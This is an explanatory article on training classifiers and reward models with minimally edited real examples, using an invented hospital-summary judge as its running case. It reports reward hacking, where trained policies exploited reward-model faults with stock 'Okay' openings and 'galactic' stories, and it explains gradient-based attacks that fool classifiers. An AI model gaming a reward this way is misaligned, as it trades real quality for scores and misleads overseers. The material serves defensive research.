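# Small edits to real examples as adversarial training data for classifiers and reward models

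## Learned judges, real data and small edits

A learned judge is a model trained to label or score text. Developers use learned judges to block harmful chatbot replies, to pick the best of several answers and, increasingly, to provide the training signal for other models. They use them in place of people, who could often give better verdicts but cannot read millions of outputs. Learned judges also make systematic mistakes. Developers can reduce some of these by making small edits to real examples, deciding the correct label or score for each edited version, and training the judge on the results.

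In an invented example, a hospital uses a language model to write summaries of medical trials, and a learned judge compares each summary with the published trial report. The language model is the policy, the model whose outputs the judge assesses. One of its summaries reads: "The trial enrolled 812 adults with high blood pressure. Over three years, 4.5% of those on the drug had a stroke, against 6.0% of those on placebo." All the figures match the report.

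### How a judge learns

A classifier sorts inputs into categories. The hospital's judge could be a classifier that returns the probability that a summary is faulty. To train it, developers collect summaries, pay doctors to label each one sound or faulty, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the label. The usual loss for a single example is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the correct label, so a confident wrong answer produces a much larger loss than a hesitant one. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, trained a safety classifier this way. It takes three sentences of a story plus a proposed fourth, and flags the fourth if it introduces a new physical injury. The starting data were 166,210 such snippets that contractors had labeled injurious, non-injurious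 or unsure. The researchers counted every "unsure" as an injury to keep the classifier cautious.

A reward model gives an answer a score, which can rank answers or train a policy. In mathematics and programming, automatic checks of the answer have largely taken over the training role. Reward models remain valuable, according to Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, for open-ended work such as counselling and fiction, where no program can verify quality. (Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the wider procedure at book length.) People tend to compare two answers more consistently than they grade one, so the training data usually consist of pairs: an input *x*, here the trial report, with a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical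 model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into a probability that a person prefers *y*⁺:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *r* is the score. Training makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the pairwise loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

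that is, minus the log sigmoid of the better answer's score minus the worse answer's score. Only the gap between the scores counts. With a gap of zero the loss is 0.69. If the model puts the better answer ahead by 2 the loss falls to 0.13, and if it puts the worse answer ahead by 2 the loss rises to 2.13. The push that a pair gives to the parameters is proportional to 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.5 at a gap of zero and about 0.0025 at a gap of 6. A pair that the model already tells apart easily therefore teaches it almost nothing, and this will matter for the choice between edited and invented examples.

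### Good test scores and blind spots

Suppose that most of the faulty summaries in the hospital's training data came from an early version of the policy, which wrote vaguely and left figures out. A judge could then separate sound summaries from faulty ones by whether they contain precise figures, without comparing those figures with the report. It would also do well on test data from the same pool. But summaries whose precise figures are false would be a blind spot, a kind of input on which the judge is systematically wrong.

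*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes such regularities as systematic gaps in a dataset. Its example is a well-known collection of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. In both the training and test portions, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where one sentence does follow, so a model can gain accuracy from the words alone. Collecting more data by the same method reproduces the gap.

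Reward models have the same weakness. RewardBench is a standard test for reward models, and Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) noticed in *reWordBench* that the correct answer to its mathematics questions was always in a typeset box, while the wrong one always followed a heading with the word "Answer". When they swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, accuracy could drop from above 95% to 73%.

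Some blind spots are so rare that an ordinary test misses them. On ordinary data, Ziegler and colleagues' story classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious snippets, a false negative rate (the share of bad examples that the judge passes as good) of about 0.08%. But contractors trying to fool it needed only 20 minutes on average to find a failure, and 13 with a tool that suggested word changes.

A judge's rare blind spot may be tolerable when the judge only filters the outputs of a fixed policy. It matters more when a policy is trained against the judge's scores, because each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the judge overrates answers with some fault, those answers become more common, and a fault that appeared in one in ten thousand test cases can become typical of the policy's output. Baldo and colleagues observed this when they trained a language model to write counselling replies,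 with a reward model's score as the only signal. The score kept rising while the result on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The share of replies that began with "Okay" went from almost none to about 60%. In a parallel run on short stories, nearly every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) had already measured the pattern, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose, roughly with the square root of the distance, and then fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of training data to this account. In their law, the achievable gain grows as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and *K*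 is the distance the policy may move. Once data are the limit, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about 11%. However, their proof assumes that whoever selects the pairs knows nothing beforehand about the quality of the answers. An editor who deliberately damages a good answer knows which answer is better, so the law does not establish whether edited pairs would raise the gain by more.

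Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on the original 30,000 or so pairs plus about 15,000 new ones that targeted the faults the policy had exploited. Test accuracy rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%, and a policy trained against the new model found mostly different faults to exploit. The new pairs consisted of whole replies by the policy, not edited ones, but the experiment shows that fixing a reward model's known faults may do little about its unknown ones.

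### Real, edited and invented examples

On-policy data are outputs that the policy itself produced in ordinary use. Off-policy data come from elsewhere, such as people, another model or a template. The terms come from reinforcement learning, and researchers now apply them to language models. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method for both kinds. On-policy data gradually become off-policy during training, because the policy keeps changing after it produces them. Baldo and colleagues discarded any output more than eight training steps old.

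An almost-on-policy example is a real output with a small change, so that most of it is still on-policy. The term is not standard, and the practice goes by other names. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, call it "tampering" when people insert bugs into code that a model wrote. Gardner and colleagues build "contrast sets" out of edited test examples. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had people rewrite texts just enough to reverse the label, and called the result "counterfactually-augmented data".

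In the hospital case, the real summary is the seed example. The edited example is the same summary with 4.5% changed to 5.4%, which reduces the drug's apparent benefit from 1.5 percentage points to 0.6. A faulty summary invented from scratch might read: "This breakthrough pill stops strokes completely, and every patient should demand it."

The judge can learn from the real summary what a good summary by this policy looks like. Real faulty summaries would be even better, but they are rare. If the policy makes an error in one summary out of 200, doctors who label 1,000 summaries will find about five with errors, assuming they miss none.

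The edited summary forms a pair with its seed in which length, tone, vocabulary and the number of figures are all identical. A judge that relies on the presence of precise figures gives both the same score, so the pairwise loss is 0.69 and the push on the parameters is strong. Over many pairs with different figures, the dependable way to bring the loss down is to compare the summary with the report. (That holds only if the edits leave no trace of their own. If the editor always made the drug look worse, the judge could learn to distrust modest results.)

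The judge can easily reject the invented summary on tone alone. After a few such examples, the score gap is wide and further ones barely change the judge, though it has learned nothing about false figures. The invented summary does give the judge examples of hype and unwarranted advice, which changing a single number would not produce.

In a film-review experiment by Kaushik and colleagues, a small neural network trained on original reviews classified 79.3% of original reviews correctly, but only 55.7% of reviews that people had minimally rewritten to reverse the sentiment. Guessing gives about 50%. When trained only on rewritten reviews, the network scored 89.1% on rewritten reviews and just 62.5% on originals. Training on both gave 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on rewritten reviews. Adding the edited reviews to the real ones therefore helped, but they did not work as a substitute. BERT,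 a larger pretrained language model, lost less accuracy on rewritten reviews when trained only on originals.

### The training aim

The aim of the method can be put in one formula. Let *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ be the real examples, let *N*(*x*ᵢ) be the neighbourhood of *x*ᵢ, meaning *x*ᵢ itself and every version of it within some small edit, and let θ stand for the judge's parameters. Then training seeks

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{x' \in N(x_i)} L\big(\theta,\, x',\, y(x')\big)$$

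where *y*(*x*′) is the correct label of the edited version and *L* is the loss. The inner part looks around each real example for the version on which the judge does worst. The outer part adjusts the judge to make those worst losses small on average. The average runs over real examples, which keeps the training close to what the judge meets in use, and the maximum pulls in errors that real data rarely show. Nobody can check every edit of a text, so in practice the worst edit that a person or a program has managed to find takes the place of the true maximum.

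*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) centres on an objective of this form for training image classifiers, but its loss keeps the original label *y* for every altered image. The paper allows only tiny changes to the pixels, on the assumption that these don't change what the picture shows. A hospital that copied the formula unchanged would label the 5.4% summary as sound, because its seed was sound, and would train the judge to overlook wrong numbers.

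The assumption can fail even for images. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and classifiers trained to ignore small changes still labelled it a 3. One classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep predicting the original label on 87% of test images under any change up to a set size. On images that the researchers had altered by hand within that limit, its predictions matched human labels 12% of the time. They also prove that constructing a distance measure that never places a differently labelled input closer than one with the same label is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. A limit on the size of an edit therefore can't guarantee, in general, that the label stays the same.

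The correct label of an edited example must be checked again, whatever the editor intended. A label-changing edit should alter the correct verdict, as the 5.4% edit does, and a label-preserving edit, such as changing "812 adults" to "812 grown-ups", should not. But an editor may accidentally correct an error in the seed, or damage a summary that was already faulty. Kaushik and colleagues had workers rewrite sentence pairs to fit a new label, had three other workers check each result, and discarded about 9% of the data. Automatic checks help with the cruder failures. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for reducing a reward model's reliance on surface cues, rejects an edited answer that shares too few words with the original, and sets a stricter limit for mathematics and code because small edits there can change correctness. But a check based on word overlap alone would accept the 5.4% summary as equivalent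 to its seed.

A judge needs both edits that should leave its score unchanged and edits that should lower it, since success on one kind is little evidence of success on the other. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested two reward models that score the individual steps of reasoning. Rephrasing or padding the text changed most samples' scores by less than 0.1. When the researchers corrupted the reasoning itself, one of the models gave some samples much lower rewards but still gave many others high ones.

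### Representativeness and coverage

Choosing how large the edits should be means trading representativeness (how closely the training examples match the errors met in use) against coverage (how many different kinds of error they include). Swapping one figure in a real summary keeps nearly everything the policy wrote, but a judge that sees only such swaps may learn little about an omitted side effect or a conclusion that the trial does not support. Larger edits can introduce those errors, but they move the text further from anything the policy would write. Examples invented from scratch can contain any error but may not resemble any real example. Even a small edit is only partly representative, because the policy wrote the surrounding text but not the error. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their inserted bugs fall outside the natural distribution of model errors. Howard, Singer and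 colleagues (2022) found minimal edits too simplistic, and report in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that looser rewrites improved sentiment classifiers on both familiar and new kinds of text. The best edit size probably depends on the judge's job. A filter on a policy that never changes can be trained on examples close to real data, whereas a reward model has to give sensible scores to outputs that the policy does not yet produce.

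## Choosing which real examples to edit and what to change

Suppose the hospital has 50,000 real summaries and can pay for 1,000 edited ones. It must decide which summaries to edit and what to change in each.

### Seeds

The simplest method is to pick seeds at random. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) took 500 random sentence pairs for each of three labels and had a language model rewrite each pair towards the other two labels, which gave 3,000 edited examples. Random seeds have the same mix of topics and styles as the real data, so they include few unusual cases. If one summary in 500 describes a trial that stopped early, 1,000 random seeds will include about two such summaries. Many seeds may also be unsuitable for the intended edit. When Gardner and colleagues edited sentences to test grammatical analysis, only a small fraction of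 the candidates were suitable, and each edit took 10 to 15 minutes.

Developers can instead start from known failures, real examples that the judge got wrong. If the judge passed a summary that omitted a side effect, an editor can restore the side effect to make a sound version, then remove a different one to make another faulty version. This gives the judge several examples that target a weakness it is known to have. But known failures are scarce and cover only weaknesses that somebody has noticed. In some apparent failures, the judge was right and the label was wrong. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) selects training examples that a baseline model misclassified, and acknowledges that some may have incorrect labels. If doctors mislabel 2% of summaries and the judge independently errs on 4%, doctors' mistakes account for about a third of the cases where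 judge and label disagree, so each failure is worth rechecking before it is edited.

Seeds near the judge's decision boundary, where its verdict switches from one label to the other, are attractive because a small edit can easily change the verdict. They may also contain fewer misleading cues. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) looked at sentence pairs on which a model's confidence in the correct label had fluctuated during training. Far fewer words were detectably linked to one label in these pairs than in a random sample of the same size.

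However, a judge is often confident about cases it gets wrong. The hospital's judge confidently rates any summary with precise figures as accurate, so a search for uncertain cases would miss the summaries whose figures most need editing. One remedy is to edit first and select afterwards. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) does this by keeping edited pairs on which an earlier reward model is uncertain or wrong.

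*A Systematic Approach for Selecting Trajectories for Data Augmentation* (2026) compares ways of choosing seeds, though for movement tracks, not text. Unusual seeds were among the most reliable choices when data were sparse. Typical seeds helped little or did harm in high-quality datasets. Uncertain seeds often helped a neural network but did little or nothing for models built from decision trees. The ranking may not carry over to text, but it varied by model, which is a reason for the hospital to run its own comparison. A sensible starting point would be mostly random seeds, plus some known failures and boundary cases, with a note of where each seed came from.

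### Edits that keep the verdict and edits that change it

Label-preserving edits test whether a judge ignores irrelevant changes, and label-changing edits test whether it responds to relevant ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that the same edit can be either kind, depending on the criterion. Making a summary more formal preserves the label if the judge checks facts, but can change it if the judge assesses tone.

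Training on both label-preserving and label-changing edits rules out two shortcuts. Suppose the hospital trains its judge only on sound summaries and label-preserving edits of them, such as "grown-ups" for "adults". The rule "a summary is sound if it discusses the same drug and disease as the report" fits every example. A judge that learns this rule is insensitive and will pass the summary that gives the stroke rate as 5.4% instead of 4.5%. If instead every edit changes a figure or a drug name and makes the summary faulty, the rule "a summary is faulty if it contains a word or number that is missing from the report" also fits every example. A judge that learns this rule is oversensitive and will reject the summary that says "grown-ups".

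Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) measured the first of these effects in *Balanced Adversarial Training*. They trained BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another, randomly replacing words with synonyms and keeping the labels. An attacker using synonyms could then change the model's correct answer in 10.6% of cases, down from 36.6% after ordinary training. But when an attacker replaced one word with its antonym, which usually changes the correct label, the model kept its old answer in 63.3% of cases, up from 57.5%. Accuracy on ordinary examples barely changed, from 84.0% to 83.8%, so a standard test would have revealed almost none of this. When the researchers trained on both synonyms and antonyms, synonym attacks succeeded in 25.7% of cases and antonym attacks in 34.3%. Both rates are lower than after ordinary training, though the synonym rate is higher than after training on synonyms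 alone.

Oversensitivity is a familiar problem in safety classifiers. XSTest, which measures it, includes the harmless question "How can I not bomb the test at school?" A classifier that treats "bomb" as a sign of violence will block it. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that its classifier wrongly flagged 4% of the benign prompts. A classifier that flags very little will raise few false alarms but miss real harm, so *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes another safety classifier, measures both kinds of error. Neither result isolates the effect of training on label-changing edits alone. Srivastava and colleagues come closer with their finding that reward models did better on two benchmarks when the training data included ties as well as pairs that differed in quality.

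Editors can also change the input and leave the policy's output alone. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) includes a test that alters a parameter in a multiple-choice question so that a different option becomes correct. The hospital could change the stroke rate in a copy of the trial report, which would make the original summary wrong. The summary would still be entirely on-policy, so the judge could not detect the fault from traces of editing in it. But the editor would have to keep the altered report consistent. If the editor changes the percentage but not the number of strokes in a later table, the judge may learn to look for contradictions within the report.

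### Contrast sets and their successors

Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets in 2020 to test models, not train them. A contrast set is a group of edited versions of one seed example, usually with a different correct label from the seed. Researchers who knew the tasks well, most of whom had built the original datasets, edited examples from ten datasets by hand. They avoided crowd workers because the distinctions a dataset is meant to test can be hard to explain to non-experts. Most edits took one to three minutes each. At that rate, 1,000 examples would take roughly 17 to 50 hours.

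Each model in the table below was at or near the best of its time on its task. The scores are percentages, but the measures differ between tasks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NLVR2 | Check a sentence against two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Classify a film review as positive or negative | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
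| MATRES | Put two events in order | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Decide which word a phrase modifies | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Decide whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Answer questions that need arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Work out whom or what a text refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Apply a stated cause to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
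| BoolQ | Answer yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Judge the timing and frequency of events | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Consistency is the share of sets in which the model gets every example right, including the seed. For *m* sets *S*₁, …, *S*ₘ it is

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(x)=y(x)\ \text{for every } x\in S_j\big]$$

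where *ŷ* is the model's answer, *y* the correct one, and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If every edit changes the label, a model that gives each edited example the same answer as its seed scores zero, however well it does on the seeds. The measure also gets stricter as sets grow. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would have a consistency of 81% on sets of two and 53% on sets of six. The BoolQ sets contain almost five edited examples each and the ROPES sets only one, so their consistency scores are not directly comparable.

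The edited examples might have been harder or badly labelled. To check this, researchers who had not written them answered at least 100 original examples and their edited versions in each of four datasets. They scored between 0.4 points (IMDb) and 6.8 points (Quoref) lower on the edited versions, a smaller drop than the models showed on the same datasets. A contrast set can reveal a model's faults but can't show that it has none, because the model may fail on an edit that nobody wrote.

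Gardner and colleagues distinguish contrast sets from adversarial examples, which they define as examples that change a model's answer while the correct label stays the same. In a contrast set, the correct label normally changes, and the editors work without consulting a model so that the examples do not reflect one model's quirks. Chen, Ji and Evans use "adversarial" more broadly, for any small edit that leads to a wrong answer, whether or not the correct label has changed. The broader sense suits training data for a particular judge, where that judge's quirks are a legitimate target.

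In *Exploring Contrast Consistency of Open-Domain Question Answering Systems on Minimally Edited Questions*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to systems that search Wikipedia for an answer. They collected 3,343 edited questions, about two thirds of them written by a language model and the rest adapted from an existing dataset. An edit could change at most three words and had to change the answer. For example, "Who wrote the music for the national anthem?" became "Who wrote the lyrics for the national anthem?" The system answered 63% of its training questions correctly and 43% of ordinary test questions, but only 20% to 25% of the edited ones, even though these were edited versions of training questions. It often retrieved the same passages for the original and edited questions.

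Adding edited questions to the training data did not reliably fix this. On one edited test set, the smaller of two versions of the search model ranked a passage containing the answer first for 25.2% of questions, down from 28.5% without the added questions. The figure rose to 29.5% when the researchers also penalised the model for representing a question and its edited version too similarly. That gain may be overstated, because they used the edited test questions to choose which training checkpoint to evaluate.

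Both studies tested systems built on BERT and its contemporaries, so their results no longer show what current models can do. The August 2026 study by Chen, Chen and colleagues applies the same approach to language models used as judges. Seven models judged whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The researchers adjusted each judge's cut-off so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of harmless edits. The judges then kept their verdicts on 94.5% of harmless edits on average, but changed them on only 31.9% of edits that pushed a claim beyond its evidence. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56.1% of those edits.

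Some edit families were much harder for the judges than others. Judges responded to 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", but to only 21.0% of edits that removed a hedge such as "may". A hospital judge with this weakness could pass "the drug prevents strokes" where the report supports only "the drug may prevent strokes". Most of the seven judges were small, inexpensive models, and the researchers did not train them on edited examples, so stronger or specially trained judges might do better.

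### When edits weaken a false association

*Competency Problems* explains how edits can remove a misleading link between the label and a single simple feature, such as the presence of a word. The paper uses the term "competency problem" for a task in which no single feature should predict the label by itself. "Amazing" may be common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader understands that "amazing that anyone paid for this" is negative. In real data, some single features do predict the label because of how people write and select examples.

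Suppose the hospital has 300 summaries with precise figures, of which 200 are sound and 100 faulty. A judge can be right about two thirds of them by calling every summary with precise figures sound. An editor writes one new version of each summary, and every new version still has precise figures. The edits change the correct label for the same share of sound summaries as faulty ones.

| Share of edits that change the label | Edited: sound | Edited: faulty | Sound share, edited only | Sound share, edited plus originals |
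|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 200 | 100 | 67% | 67% |
| Half | 150 | 150 | 50% | 58% |
| All | 100 | 200 | 33% | 50% |

If *p* is the original share of sound summaries and *s* is the share of edits that change the label, the share of sound summaries after editing is *p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*s*. This equals one half at *s* = ½ for any *p*. The paper proves a more general result in which edits can also add or remove the feature. The association is absent from the edited data if it was absent from the original data, if the edit always flips the feature, or if the label changes half the time. According to the paper, only the last condition is practical for text, and it recommends changing roughly half the labels.

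The result applies only to the edited data. If a developer trains on equal numbers of originals and edits and leaves the feature in place, changing all of the edits' labels removes the association, as the last column shows. Changing half of them would only weaken it. The right proportion therefore depends on the final training mix, so a developer should count labels in that mix.

The proof also assumes that features are independent, and that whether the label changes is unrelated to which features the editor alters. The paper calls these assumptions very strong and unrealistic for human edits. An editor who turns "the greatest film" into "the most horrendous film" changes the word and the label together, so "horrendous" is still a sign of a negative review. This may explain the paper's results on the 2020 contrast sets. In BoolQ, where the label changed about 43% of the time for a typical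 word, almost no word had a detectable association with the label after editing. In IMDb, where every edit changed the label, the associations looked much the same as before.

A developer may not want to remove every association. According to the paper, someone who only wants to classify ordinary film reviews can usefully rely on the word "amazing". The case for removing such shortcuts is stronger for a reward model, because a policy trained against it may exploit them.

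### Relabelling edited examples

The counts above are only as reliable as the labels, so the labels need to be checked. The editor should first record the seed, the exact change, the intended label and the reason, for example "4.5% changed to 5.4%; sound to faulty; contradicts the trial report." A second person then labels the edited summary using the ordinary instructions, without seeing that record. Mixing in unedited summaries helps keep reviewers from assuming that every text contains a fault. For a reward model, the reviewer can compare the two versions in random order and should be free to call a tie.

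The developer adds the example to the training set if the new label matches the intended one, and otherwise discards it or asks a third person to decide. Zhang and colleagues generally had two people answer each machine-written question and discarded questions on which the two disagreed. They skipped one or both people when the language model's answer matched a search engine's or the first person's, which saved money but made the check less independent.

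In the overclaiming study, a careful check removed many of the edits. Three people labelled 478 pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited or what the editor had intended. Of 288 edits meant to change the verdict, the majority judged that 246 did. Of 190 edits meant to be harmless, only 96 were kept. Nearly all the discarded harmless edits came from two families of edits that made sentences longer, which the researchers dropped entirely because the labellers agreed too rarely.

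They traced part of the trouble to the language model that wrote the edits. It had padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but add a claim. For 67.4% of the padded sentences in the first batch, a majority of labellers thought the meaning had changed. Rewording the model's instructions three times did not solve the problem, but an automatic filter for a fixed list of phrases brought the figure down to 10.9%.

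The remaining disagreement arose because the labelling guide did not cover whether describing something more precisely changes the claim. One labeller thought it usually did, while the other two almost never thought so. When this happens, the developer should settle the rule and relabel the whole edit family, because discarding the disputed examples would leave the judge untrained on a distinction it will have to make in use. For example, if the hospital's doctors disagree about whether "about 5%" is an acceptable rendering of 4.5%, the hospital needs a policy on rounding.

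Language models can do some of the checking. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested two of them on 529 edited reviews that people had relabelled, including 89 in which the edit had failed to change the label as intended. The automatic check rejected 84% of the failed edits and raised the share of correct examples from 83% to 94%. But it also rejected half of the edits that people had judged correct, partly for awkward wording or other changes in meaning that the human labels did not cover. A developer who can easily produce more edits can accept that loss. If doctors wrote the edits, it makes more sense to send the rejected ones back for human review.

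## Searching automatically for the most damaging small change

When edits are written without testing them on the judge, it already handles many of them correctly. A search program tries candidate edits on the judge and keeps the ones that raise its loss the most. This approximates the inner maximum in the training objective. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers because an image is a grid of numbers, and a program can change each number by any amount.

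### Projected gradient descent

The standard search method for images is projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues used both to attack classifiers and to train them. It relies on the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each pixel, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. The program works as follows:

1. Add a small random change to the real image, keeping every pixel within a limit ε of its original value.
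2. Run the classifier and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. If a pixel has moved further than ε from its original value, put it back at the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In symbols, each round computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)$$

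where sgn keeps only the sign of each number and Π is the projection. A cheaper method, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by the full ε in a single step.

Suppose a linear classifier gives a picture the score 0.5*x*₁ − 1.0*x*₂ + 0.25*x*₃, a positive score means "cat", and each input may change by up to 0.1. To lower the score as far as possible, the program lowers *x*₁ and *x*₃ and raises *x*₂, each by 0.1. The score falls by 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.175, so a picture that scored 0.15 now scores −0.025 and is no longer classified as a cat. In general, if each input may change by up to ε, the largest possible fall is ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

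That sum grows with the number of inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If every weight has size 0.01 and each number may move by 8/255 (about 0.03), changes that all push the score the same way can shift it by 0.96. If each number moves by the same amount but up or down at random, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.02, so random testing gives little idea of the worst case.

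For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so one full step finds the worst change. In a neural network, the gradient shifts as the image changes, so the program takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

### Training on the attacked images

Adversarial training runs this search during training and updates the classifier on the altered images, keeping their original labels. Mądry and colleagues tried it first on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A normally trained network classified 99.2% of test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack. An adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on unaltered digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which took 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points.

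CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, was harder. Normal training gave 95.2% accuracy on ordinary photographs, and adversarial training lowered this to 87.3%. When the attack could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy was 45.8%. That was still a large gain over no defence. In *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025), an attack reduced a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.78% to zero.

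Robustness depended on both the strength of the search and the size of the network. Networks trained on one-step attacks with a large ε learned to handle the narrow range of changes that such attacks produce, but had no resistance to projected gradient descent, a stronger attack. Very small networks trained against projected gradient descent ended up giving every image the same label.

To check whether the search was missing much more damaging changes, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This suggests that other gradient-based searches would do little better, though rare, more damaging changes that such searches miss could still exist.

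### The conflict with ordinary accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that a loss like the fall from 95.2% to 87.3% is unavoidable in some tasks, so the training method may not be at fault. In their invented task, one feature matches the correct label 95% of the time. Many other features are each almost useless alone, but their average predicts the label correctly more than 99% of the time. For example, 10,000 such features are enough if each has a mean shifted 0.03 towards the label and a standard deviation of 1.

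An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 makes the average of those features point to the wrong label. A classifier that relies on the weak features is then right less than 1% of the time, while one that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy. More generally, if the strong feature is right with probability *p*, any classifier with ordinary accuracy 1 − δ has accuracy of at most *p*δ/(1 − *p*) under attack. With *p* = 0.95, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy is at most 19% accurate under attack, however much data it is trained on.

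In their image experiments, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, particularly for digits, and reduced it when there were many. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reported a similar conflict between accuracy and robustness across 18 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One of its fitted curves implies that raising accuracy from 60% to 80% shrinks the change needed to fool a classifier by about two thirds.

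Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, disputed both arguments. The 18 classifiers differed in design as well as accuracy, so accuracy might not explain the difference. In the invented task, the attacker's shift also changes the correct label, because the weak features together then outweigh the strong one and make the opposite label more probable. A classifier that keeps the old label makes the same mistake as a hospital judge that still calls the 5.4% summary sound.

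They proposed separating changes that produce another realistic image from changes that do not. To do this exactly, they built a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by known amounts. An unrestricted search could alter any pixel within a limit, while a realistic search could alter only the settings that generated the image, such as its rotation, and then redrew the letter. For clothing, faces and handwritten characters, whose true settings are unknown, they approximated the settings with a separate generative model for each class.

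The unrestricted search nearly always produced unrealistic images. When the researchers looked for the realistic letter closest to an altered one, they almost always recovered the original. They then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. More data reduced both ordinary errors and vulnerability to realistic changes, but barely affected vulnerability to unrestricted ones.

Training on realistic changes improved ordinary accuracy, especially when data were scarce. The benefit shrank where the generative model was poor and almost disappeared for clothing, but training on worst-case rotations and shifts of the real images restored it. Training on unrestricted changes made the task harder because the network also had to learn to resist patterns of noise. The network then needed about 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of normal training.

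For a model that judges text, the closest equivalent of a realistic change is an edit that the policy could plausibly have written. The experiments support using such edits if the aim is to reduce errors in ordinary use, although they were run on small images with small networks.

### Kinds of change absent from training

A classifier that resists one kind of change may not resist another. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 classifiers against eight kinds of attack, including warping, compression artefacts and simulated fog and snow. They scored each classifier's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by training directly against that attack. The table covers classifiers trained against attacks that limit how much each pixel can change, as in Mądry and colleagues' work. "Unforeseen" is the average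 score on six kinds of attack that they had not trained on.

| Pixel limit in training (out of 255) | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Same kind of attack | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal training | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

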